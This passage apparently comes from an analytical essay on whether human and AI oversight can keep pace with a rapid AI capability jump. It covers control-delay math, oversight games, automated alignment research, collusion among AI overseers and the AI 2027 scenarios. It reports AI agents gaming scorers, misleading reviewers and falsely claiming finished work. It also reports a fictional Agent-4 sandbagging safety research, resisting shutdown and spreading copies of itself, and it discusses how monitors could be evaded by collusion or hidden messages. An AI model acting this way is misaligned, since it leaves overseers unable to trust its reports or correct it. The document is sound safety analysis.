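The error shrinks only if *c* is larger than *a*, so that the correction outweighs the growth, and *cd* is less than 1. Both conditions can hold only if *ad* is less than 1. An exact analysis gives the same limit.

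An error growing at rate *a* doubles every (ln 2)/*a*, so the longest tolerable delay, 1/*a*, is about 1.44 doubling times. If the error doubles every four months, overseers have less than 5.8 months to complete their control loop. If it doubles every week, they have about ten days.

This limit is why a person can balance a broom on a fingertip but not a pencil, which falls before the hand can react. A stronger correction shortens the delay the system can tolerate, because a strong response to old information overshoots. If the correction is twice as strong as the growth (*c* = 2*a*), the longest tolerable delay falls from 1.44 to about 0.87 doubling times. A company that reacts to each late report with drastic changes could make its system less stable.

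If growth is faster than exponential, *a* keeps rising, and any fixed delay eventually becomes too long. Suppose *r* is 1.5, the singularity comes after two years, and errors grow at the same rate as capability. Overseers who need three months to respond lose control after a year and a half, when capability has risen 16-fold. If they cut their delay to one month, they keep control for four months longer.

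Overseers also need enough information. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate for a controller that receives its observations through a limited channel. To stabilise an error that grows exponentially, the channel must carry at least one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) per doubling time. Each time the error doubles, so does the range of states the system could be in, and one bit halves that range again. If several independent errors are growing, their required rates add up.

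Getting one correct answer a week can be harder than it sounds because, under the theorem, only bits that bear on the error count. A company may receive millions of lines of logs without learning whether its agents are online. The information missing at OpenAI amounted to very little data.

### Where the analogy may fail

These results apply to AI only by analogy. They concern a measurable error that follows a simple equation, whereas nobody has a way to measure how far an AI system has strayed from what people want. Error also need not grow at the same rate as capability. A model can become twice as capable while misbehaving less often, as the newer Claude models did in Anthropic's simulations.

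The delay condition is too strict where overseers can shut the system down. It describes steering, in which a weak correction has to keep counteracting a growing error. A shutdown stops the whole error at once, so even a very late one is enough if the switch still works and the damage is reversible.

In other ways the condition is too lenient. It allows an error to become large before it shrinks, and by then the error may have killed people or let a system make copies of itself that overseers can't retrieve. It also assumes that the error doesn't adapt to the overseers' corrections. An AI system that learned which behaviour triggered a correction could hide that behaviour, and a longer delay would give it more opportunity to do so. The condition also doesn't apply to a discontinuous leap, which has no steady rate to compare with the delay.

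Even so, comparing delay with doubling time is a useful check because it shows which kinds of oversight could plausibly keep up with a jump.

### Delays in practice

The delay *d* is the total time taken by every step in the control loop. If a company takes 10 days to notice a fault in its model, 5 to agree on a response, 45 to retrain the model and 20 to test the result, the delay is 80 days. That is fast enough only if the fault takes more than about 55 days to double. Halving the time to agree on a response would save only 2.5 days, while retraining takes up more than half the total.

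Outside review can take longer still. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. It published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the July date.

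The table below converts some real delays into the shortest doubling time with which each could keep up:

| Delay | Length | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests: from the first unsanctioned action to ending the runs | about 3 days | 2 days |
| OpenAI: from agents getting back online to the next alert | 11 days | 8 days |
| METR: from the date of Anthropic's models to the published review | 113 days | 78 days |
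| Anthropic: from the January incident to its discovery | about 7 months | 5 months |
| European Union: from the proposal of the AI Act to its entry into force | about 39 months | 27 months |

Anthropic reports that the length of the software tasks its models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If errors grew at that pace, the first three delays would be short enough, but the last two would be too long. If research became ten times faster, the longest tolerable delay would fall to about 17 days, and METR's review would also be too slow.

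The table understates how quickly the law can respond, because legislators can set limits in advance, as engineers do for a fuel injector pump, and give a regulator the power to act quickly. The years of delay matter when a new kind of system makes the old limits unsuitable. Anthropic makes a similar point about institutions in general, noting that more intelligence doesn't make it possible to hold elections sooner than a constitution allows.

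Incident review could also become slower as systems improve, because there would be more incidents to review. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have done harm, but a reviewer who has to get through thousands of minor cases may reach a serious one late.

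### When the system thinks faster than its overseers

A system that has stopped improving can still be too fast for people to direct easily. Aguirre illustrates the difficulty with an imagined chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of her company's speed. During an eight-hour day at her desk, the staff do ten 40-hour weeks of work. If she spends a week thinking about a merger, they must wait almost a year for an answer or go ahead without her. After a two-week holiday, she returns to a company that has run without her for nearly two years.

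This would leave her much less time to correct mistakes. Suppose the damage from a bad policy doubles every six months of the staff's time, which is less than four days of hers. Under the delay condition, she would have about five days to notice the damage, decide on a remedy and see that the staff carry it out. An ordinary chief executive in the same position would have almost nine months.

The analogy probably exaggerates the problem for a well-run company, because its staff could bring her only the most important decisions. Real chief executives already control organisations whose daily work they can't follow. But she would depend on the staff to choose which decisions she saw.

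AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI risk, describes a more general argument about speed. AI may change technology and society very rapidly. People need time to make choices that are better than random, so faster change leaves them with less influence over what happens. If change is fast enough, they will have almost no influence, and a future that nobody chose is likely to be bad for people.

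The argument doesn't require AI systems to have bad motives, so it applies even to systems that obey every order. Its weakest step may be the assumption that people will keep making decisions at the same pace. AI tools could summarise evidence, draft laws and test proposals, which would let people make good decisions much faster. But the tools can't speed up every step, and a parliament that gets a perfect summary in a minute might still need months to agree on what it wants.

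### Larger steps and fewer warnings

People learn much of what they know about AI systems by using them, so the size of the step between models matters as well as the pace of progress. For example, two developers' systems might both become about a thousand times more capable in ten months. If one developer releases a new model at every doubling, the public sees ten models and uses each for a month. If the other releases a model only after every 32-fold gain, the public sees two and uses each for five months.

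The first developer's customers meet each new danger in a mild form, but they have only a month to understand it before the next model arrives. The second developer's customers have more time with each model, but the next one will be 32 times as capable as anything they have tested. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns about the second pattern because society never sees the intermediate models.

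People who expect gradual growth reply that it gives warning, because weaker systems will misbehave before stronger ones do and alarm people while the damage is still small. The incidents of 2026 partly support this. The attack on Hugging Face caused limited damage, and *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI's disclosure also seems to have prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

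Smooth growth can still be too fast for overseers, so it helps most when it is also slow. If capability doubles every week, overseers have only about ten days to act on a warning. The warning also has to apply to later systems. Overseers who catch a weak model in clumsy deception learn to look for clumsy deception, but a stronger model may not make the same mistakes.

### Speed limits and capability thresholds

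If the danger is that capabilities grow faster than people can correct problems, people could slow the growth. Chan and colleagues recommend "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth", and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions limits on how much capability may rise per month. This idea has some support inside the industry. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

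The delay condition could be used to set such a limit. Suppose errors grow as fast as capability, and a full round of review and correction takes 113 days, the time METR's review alone took. Capability could then rise by at most about 30% a month. Because instability begins at that rate, a regulator would want a limit well below it. Halving the exponential growth rate would give a limit of roughly 14% a month.

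But there is no agreed scale for measuring this growth. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but the same improvement is exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A limit of 14% a month could therefore be strict or meaningless depending on the scale, and a company would have an incentive to argue for one that suits it. METR's eleven weeks of work also produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, too wide a range to show whether anyone has broken a limit.

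Regulators might do better to limit something easier to observe. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. A regulator could go further and require, say, 90 days of testing before a new model may help design its successor. This would give overseers a fixed period for each round, however capable the models became. It would not cap how much a model gains in one round, so it would work best with a limit on the computing power used in each round. It could also miss faster loops, such as agents that improve their own scaffolding between training runs.

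A developer can instead use capability thresholds, agreeing in advance that once its models can do a certain thing, it will pause until specified safeguards are in place. The pause gives overseers time to catch up, and nobody has to measure the rate of growth. But the developer has to notice that its models have reached the threshold before they are far past it. METR's review suggests this could easily go wrong, because Anthropic's models may have crossed an early warning threshold months before outsiders said so publicly.

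A company that judges its own position against a sharp threshold can also be tempted to report that it is still below it. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. No rule should depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2 when the uncertainty is many times larger. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

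Developers could compensate by setting thresholds below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. If a model might become three times as capable before anyone finishes testing it, the threshold has to be a third of that level. Developers would then have to pause when nothing seemed wrong, which is hard to justify to investors. A discontinuous leap could defeat even this precaution, since one model could be below the threshold and the next far above the dangerous level.

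Overseers can also respond faster. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen respond almost immediately to the actions they recognise. Retraining and outside review will still take weeks or months unless AI systems do much of that work too, and people would then have to decide how much to trust those systems.

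## A widening skill gap, and oversight by other AI systems

Faster monitoring helps only if the overseers, human or AI, can tell good work from bad. A capability jump would make that harder, because they would have to assess plans, code and research that they could not produce themselves.

People can often check work they couldn't have done themselves. Someone who can't solve a difficult sudoku, for example, can still check a finished one. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith distinguishes strategies that people could not have thought of from strategies that they could not recognise as harmful even while a system was carrying them out. Overseers may still catch a system using the first kind, but they would need help to recognise the second. Carlsmith expects this second problem with superintelligence and thinks the help would have to be superhuman.

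### Four games between an overseer and a stronger system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in skill grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard":

- **Mafia:** the Guards are five villagers who must work out, by talking and voting, which player is secretly eliminating them.
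- **Debate:** two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard decides which answer is right.
- **Backdoor Code:** Houdini hides a flaw in a program, and the Guard inspects the code.
- **Wargames:** Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates the story and decides who won.

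They scored the games with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and Houdini's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the Guard wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Each model has one rating as a Guard and another as Houdini. A Guard has a 50% chance of beating a Houdini with the same rating, and wins one game in eleven against a Houdini rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues compared both ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

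General skill helped Guards and Houdinis by different amounts. In Mafia, models improved faster at detecting deception than at deceiving. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. Houdinis improved faster only in Backdoor Code, where stronger models mostly wrote more backdoors that worked, without hiding them any better.

From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of successful oversight when the system's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's:

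| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge picking answers at random would be right half the time. Success becomes even less likely as the skill gap widens.

These estimates already allow for help from intermediate systems. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a model that is stronger still. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the game favours the Guard by 400 points when both models are equally capable, the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and general skill carries over fully into the game. The formula then gives:

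| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

A discontinuous leap would leave overseers with only the top row, because no intermediate systems would exist. Extra steps don't always help, either. Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best if Houdini has the advantage at equal capability.

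The games are very different from real oversight. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and a model that has learned to deceive might behave differently. People could often spot the backdoors easily, and describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than escaping. The narrator also reused stock material, and the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the Wargames transcripts. The models were far weaker than those of 2026. Real overseers can also do things the Guards couldn't, such as refusing to run suspicious code. The results still suggest that overseers should prefer tasks in which extra skill helps the defence more than the attack, but it would be a mistake to read the percentages as forecasts.

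### Each generation overseeing the next

Nested oversight is also the main proposal for keeping control through a capability jump. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version before criticising it. Human researchers and many copies of the current AI agent, Agent N, work out how to align its successor, Agent N+1. They then estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is secretly scheming. If the probability is low enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which helps assess Agent N+2. People do less of the research as the agents improve.

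The case for automating alignment research is mostly about speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith worries that AI labour could accelerate capability research while safety research still depends on a few slow humans. He suggests aiming for AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Building these systems should be easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, and they could then help align one, with people supervising them throughout.

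The proposal has four main premises:

- The first AI helpers are trustworthy.
- Checking safety research is easier than producing it.
- Safety research speeds up as much as capability research.
- Overseers catch errors before the next generation inherits them.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Some of the best evidence that AI can speed up safety research comes from an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model using only the judgements of a much weaker one. The weak model stood in for people, and the strong one for a system more capable than people.

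The score was the share of the "performance gap" that a method recovered. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong student would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. A method that brings the student to 70% has recovered half the gap. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% for about $18,000.

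The agents had developed their methods on a set of chat questions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also recovered 94% of the gap on maths problems and 47% on coding. The second-best recovered 75% on maths but made the coding results worse. One of the leading methods produced no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system.

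The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, bypassing the weak teacher. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found.

A more basic limitation is that the score depended on correct answers the researchers already had. The agents could try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever raised the score. People overseeing a superintelligence would have no such answers to the questions that worried them most. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

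In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner came closer to the actual proposal by having a weaker Claude model align a stronger one (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. Anthropic's full training closed 72% of the gap in the released Opus 4.8.

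That result is impressive for a few days' work, but the two models were nearly equal in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index, so the experiment provides little evidence about a large gap. It also covered only ten known kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Another version of the report has a more careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

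Both experiments show that AI can speed up safety research when there is a score to improve. Capability research has more of these scores, and Chen and colleagues warn that safety may therefore improve more slowly. In their main experiments, agents could test an idea with about half an hour of training on one chip, but some serious failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days. Carlsmith takes some comfort that capability researchers also have work that is hard to evaluate, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve that problem. He adds that during a capability jump, companies might solve it too late to leave enough time for safety.

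### Errors that reviewers miss

Whether checking is easier than producing depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes work that improves a measurable result, ordinary science, and conceptual work that people can assess only by thinking about it. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster. Experiments take more effort to check, but scientists have a good record of evaluating them. They have a much worse record with conceptual arguments, such as those about how a system will behave in circumstances nobody can test. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental safety research, and hopes it would help people evaluate the rest.

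So far, reviewers seem able to keep up with the agents. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to invent them. But they expect that agents that optimise only for results will eventually produce ideas that are much harder to verify.

Bowkis and colleagues think reviewers could miss serious errors even if no agent were scheming. Developers train agents on human approval, so the errors that survive training will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would never make and a reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested.

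Scientists usually correct such errors in later work. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an "aether", and physicists gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. Safety researchers may not get the same chance, because they might discover that a safety assessment was wrong only by releasing a dangerous system. An error can also spread. If agents design a flawed test of honesty and their successors train against it, every later system could learn to pass the test without being honest.

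Even correct research can lead to the wrong conclusion if people count the same evidence more than once. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if Agent N+1 is safe as if it is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent results would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption and amount to only one piece of evidence, the probability is still 33%. Reviewers could check each paper carefully without noticing that the evidence overlaps.

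The first helpers may also be untrustworthy. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. In the August experiments, Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 research attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 both to do the research and to look for cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because the model still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its reasoning, but future models may not.

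### How risk builds up over many handovers

A small chance of failure at each handover can become a large one over a whole capability jump. Suppose each handover succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, and one failure is enough to lose control for good. The probability of still having control after *n* handovers is *s<sup>n</sup>*:

| Success at each handover | After 10 handovers | After 20 handovers |
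|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Engels and colleagues express the same idea as a "control half-life", the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half. If each handover fails with probability *p* and handovers are a time *τ* apart, the half-life is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}\,\tau$$

If each handover has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one has failed reaches 50% after about 13.5 handovers. A company that replaced its overseeing systems once a year would reach that point after more than 13 years, but one that replaced them every month would reach it in just over a year. Replacing the systems more often therefore makes a failure likely sooner, even if each handover is just as safe.

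A rapid capability jump may also make each handover less safe, because it leaves less time for repair. Suppose each handover has a 5% chance of failing, overseers can fix a failure until the next handover, and they find 80% of failures within three months. With handovers three months apart, the chance of an unrepaired failure falls to 1% per handover, and control survives twenty handovers with probability 0.82, compared with 0.36 without repair. If handovers are a week apart and overseers find failures at the same steady rate, they catch only about 12% in time, and the probability of surviving twenty handovers drops to 0.41.

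If there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw ruins all twenty handovers, and otherwise none fail, control survives all twenty with probability 0.95. When faults are correlated in this way, repeating the handover adds no new risk. But correlation also makes each handover more likely to fail, because several reviewers can miss the same fault.

Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 20% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of these faults. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they all miss about 10%, and adding a hundred more reviewers with that blind spot would barely help.

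Models do make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o and by versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Those models are now old, and the correlation depends on the task. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.25 when two models judged whether the same claims were true. Yet both models accepted 13.3% of the false claims, and using models from different families did not eliminate these shared errors.

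Nobody knows the success rate of a handover, and there is no reason to expect it to stay constant. If the risk started at 5% and halved with each handover, control would survive any number of handovers with probability 0.90. If the risk doubled each time instead, the probability would fall to 0.41 after four handovers. The proposal depends on safety research reducing the risk at roughly the first rate while the systems become harder to oversee.

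### Superintelligent overseers

At the end of this process, the overseers might have to be superintelligent themselves. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible, but not obviously true, that only a superintelligent agent, or a group of them, could stop another superintelligent agent from taking over.

If people can't stop superintelligent agents themselves, adding AI overseers isn't enough to keep those agents under control. Suppose ten superintelligent agents watch an eleventh and are strong enough to stop it. If all eleven cooperated, nobody could stop them. The arrangement would protect people only while the overseers were unwilling or unable to cooperate with the system they were watching.

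AI systems might not need a secret plan to cooperate. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. Neither case involved superintelligence or a group of overseers, but both are reasons to test the whole group as well as each agent.

Carlsmith lists several ways to make collusion harder. People could limit communication between systems, as Drexler also suggests, have another program reword the systems' output to disrupt hidden messages, or plant harmful outputs to see whether the overseers report them. These measures seem useful against systems of roughly human ability. Carlsmith calls relying on them against superintelligence "extremely dicey", because a superintelligent system might be better than people at finding ways to collude.

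The hypothesis could be false if weaker or more specialised systems that people had good reason to trust, perhaps like Drexler's services, could together provide the oversight. Carlsmith thinks it may be possible to build superhuman oversight from such systems. He still expects restrictions on a system's options to work best before superintelligence, and thinks that by the time superintelligence arrives, people would also need a mature science of shaping a system's motives.

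### Whether automation means less oversight

Piper objects that human oversight would shrink by design, because companies want AI research to go faster than people can follow. She imagines the head of a research laboratory reading an AI-written report on the most powerful models ever built. The next report arrives almost before the laboratory head has finished the first. Two years' work has taken two weeks, according to a summary by a system she isn't sure she can trust. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Piper quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable.

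OpenAI says automated research will produce models that directly improve people's lives. Anthropic expects people to move from doing research to checking it, and to work with AI on tools for verifying other AI systems' output. It thinks slowing down would probably be good if everyone slowed down, but a company that paused alone would mostly let another take the lead.

These reasons for going ahead don't answer Piper's concern that people won't understand what is happening. Anthropic largely shares that concern. It warns that the rare misalignment in present models could compound as those models build their successors, and that people might fail to build the tools needed to notice it.

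Piper's argument is less convincing if it means that less human attention always weakens control of a system. If people check one action in a hundred and an escape takes ten actions, there is a 90% chance that they check none of the ten. An AI monitor could check every action. Skilled engineers had written Anthropic's code, but the company estimates that an AI reviewer reading every change to it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website and missed the rest.

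People would still have to find out how well the monitors work. They could plant known faults in each generation's research and allow the next handover only if the AI reviewers caught nearly all of them. This would use scarce human attention well and give a rough estimate of the success rate on which the whole proposal depends. The estimate would probably be too optimistic, though, because people can plant only the kinds of fault that they, or the systems they already trust, know how to make.

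## What is predicted if control holds, and if it fails

Nobody knows how often one generation of AI systems could safely oversee the next, so anyone who forecasts the results of a capability jump has to make an assumption about control. That assumption can change the forecast more than any fact about the technology.

### How one assumption drives a forecast

Let "failure" mean a catastrophic loss of control. Its overall probability is

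$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{jump})\,P(\text{failure}\mid\text{jump}) + P(\text{no jump})\,P(\text{failure}\mid\text{no jump})$$

where the vertical bar means "given". Purely as an illustration, take a 30% chance of a jump and a 10% chance of failure without one:

| Chance of failure given a jump | Contribution with a jump | Contribution without a jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 7% | 10% |
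| 50% | 15% | 7% | 22% |
| 100% | 30% | 7% | 37% |

Forecasters could agree about how likely a jump is and still give overall probabilities of losing control that differ almost fourfold. A forecaster who thinks speed makes no difference to control could say 10%, while one who thinks nobody could keep control through a jump could say 37%.

Forecasters can also agree on the total chance of failure while disagreeing about the probabilities behind it. Someone who puts the chance of a jump at 60%, and the chance of failure given a jump at 30%, also arrives at 22%. If a jump began, this person would put the chance of failure at 30%, while the forecaster in the middle row would put it at 50%.

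The equation also shows when the chance of a jump is worth arguing about. Raising that chance by one percentage point adds nothing to the total in the top row and 0.9 points in the bottom row.

### What forecasters expect from faster progress

A small survey found roughly this pattern among real forecasters. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute helped survey eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting events in general. Both groups estimated the chance that AI progress would at least triple in speed before 2029, and the chance of extreme events if it did.

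Tripling meant that some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much computing power to reach the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

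The median expert gave tripling a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outdo human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians moved to 20.5% and 18%, so the groups nearly agreed on how likely the jump was.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about its effects. The survey asked about four extreme events, using measures such as disasters on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so the gap remained.

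The experts generally thought a tripling would imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people. Superforecasters were split on whether it would, and many expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the worst effects even if AGI arrived.

METR calls the results only suggestive, since there were few participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The questions also weren't about control. A disaster could happen while people fully controlled AI, and energy use might double because everyone was getting richer.

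Superforecasters are no longer more cautious than experts about capability on at least one measure. In a June 2026 panel reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. That forecast isn't conditional on a capability jump, so it can't show whether the two groups now agree more about what a jump would do. In *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues describe a similar split among observers of automated AI research. Some expect it to impair people's ability to understand and control AI, and others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

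### The two endings of *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) uses a detailed story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain to try to explain how control would fail. The company's AI systems take over more and more of its research. By September 2027, it is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, which think about 50 times as fast as people and make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week.

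Agent-4 is misaligned. Its goals are to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence of this but no proof. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as though Agent-4 had been deliberately doing it badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, but they also give false alarms. A Chinese rival is only two months behind.

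The story divides in October 2027, when a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4:

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's decision | Continue at nearly full speed | Slow down and investigate, by 6 votes to 4 |
| What happens to Agent-4 | It designs a successor loyal to itself | OpenBrain shuts it down |
| Later systems | People can't follow their reasoning | The first ones reason in English that people can read |
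| Outcome | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | A small committee controls a superintelligence |

In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-4 doesn't need to escape. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in the podcast interview AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so an escaped system would have little computing power and might get caught. If it stays and seems trustworthy, he says, the company will hand it more and more decisions, and then the government will too.

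Lifland places the point of no return around the end of 2027, more than two years before anyone dies. During those years, officials may still formally approve decisions, but they approve what the AI systems recommend. Anyone who judged control by whether people still had the authority to stop the systems could easily miss when people lost control.

The slowdown ending needs several things to go right. OpenBrain cuts off the private channel through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, asks isolated copies the same questions, and catches them in contradictory lies. It then shuts Agent-4 down without resistance. The replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning and would notice any serious plotting. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By January 2028, the researchers have used Safer-1 to develop a training method that makes its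 successor aligned.

The slowdown ending in *AI 2027* relies on the good fortune of solving alignment in two or three months. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a good ending that didn't rely on this, but couldn't come up with one that seemed realistic. *AI 2027* also states that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), drops the assumption that Agent-4 doesn't resist being shut down. Agent-4 foresees its shutdown and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The American president orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy, and OpenBrain does, but by then Agent-4 is running in China. It later spreads copies of itself around the world. The scenario also gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, so the shutdown isn't the only reason events turn out differently. Even so,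 a shutdown order is much less effective once the system has prepared for it.

The two scenarios help show what a person has to believe to expect one outcome or the other. Someone who thinks that an AI's readable reasoning would expose a plot, and that alignment would then take a few months to solve, has reason to be fairly hopeful even about a very fast jump. The scenarios are not evidence that such events will happen, and their exact details are bound to be wrong. Lifland recalls that the authors gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the kind of goals their AI ends up with.

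### How the authors have revised their forecasts

The authors' single most likely year for the arrival of AGI was 2027, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to a note to *AI 2027*. They have since forecast a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

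*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. It put real progress at about 70% to 90% of the pace in the scenario. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, a few months later than in the scenario. The prediction that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026 seems to have been wrong.

They also made very fast jumps less likely in their model, after realising it had left out the time a company needs to train a new system before benefiting from better methods. They clarified that their dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slowed AI down, the dates would be wrong, but that would not show that the model was wrong.

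None of these revisions tests the scenario's assumptions about control. Progress could match the predicted pace exactly and Agent-4's real counterpart could still be easy to correct, or progress could take twice as long and end as the scenario does. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### Anthropic's three futures

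Anthropic describes three possible futures in *When AI builds itself*. They differ mainly in how much of AI research people still direct.

In the first scenario, progress stalls. Larger models and more data might not produce good research judgement, or chips and electricity might run short. Governments would have the most time to adapt, but people would still have to cope with the systems that already exist. In the first weeks of one security programme, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, faster than defenders could fix them. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, because it has not yet seen a plateau in any capability it measures.

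In the second future, AI does most of the research while people choose its direction and judge the results. Anthropic thinks this is probably where things are heading. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. People would still control the systems, but they could use them to watch whole populations or to tailor propaganda to each individual.

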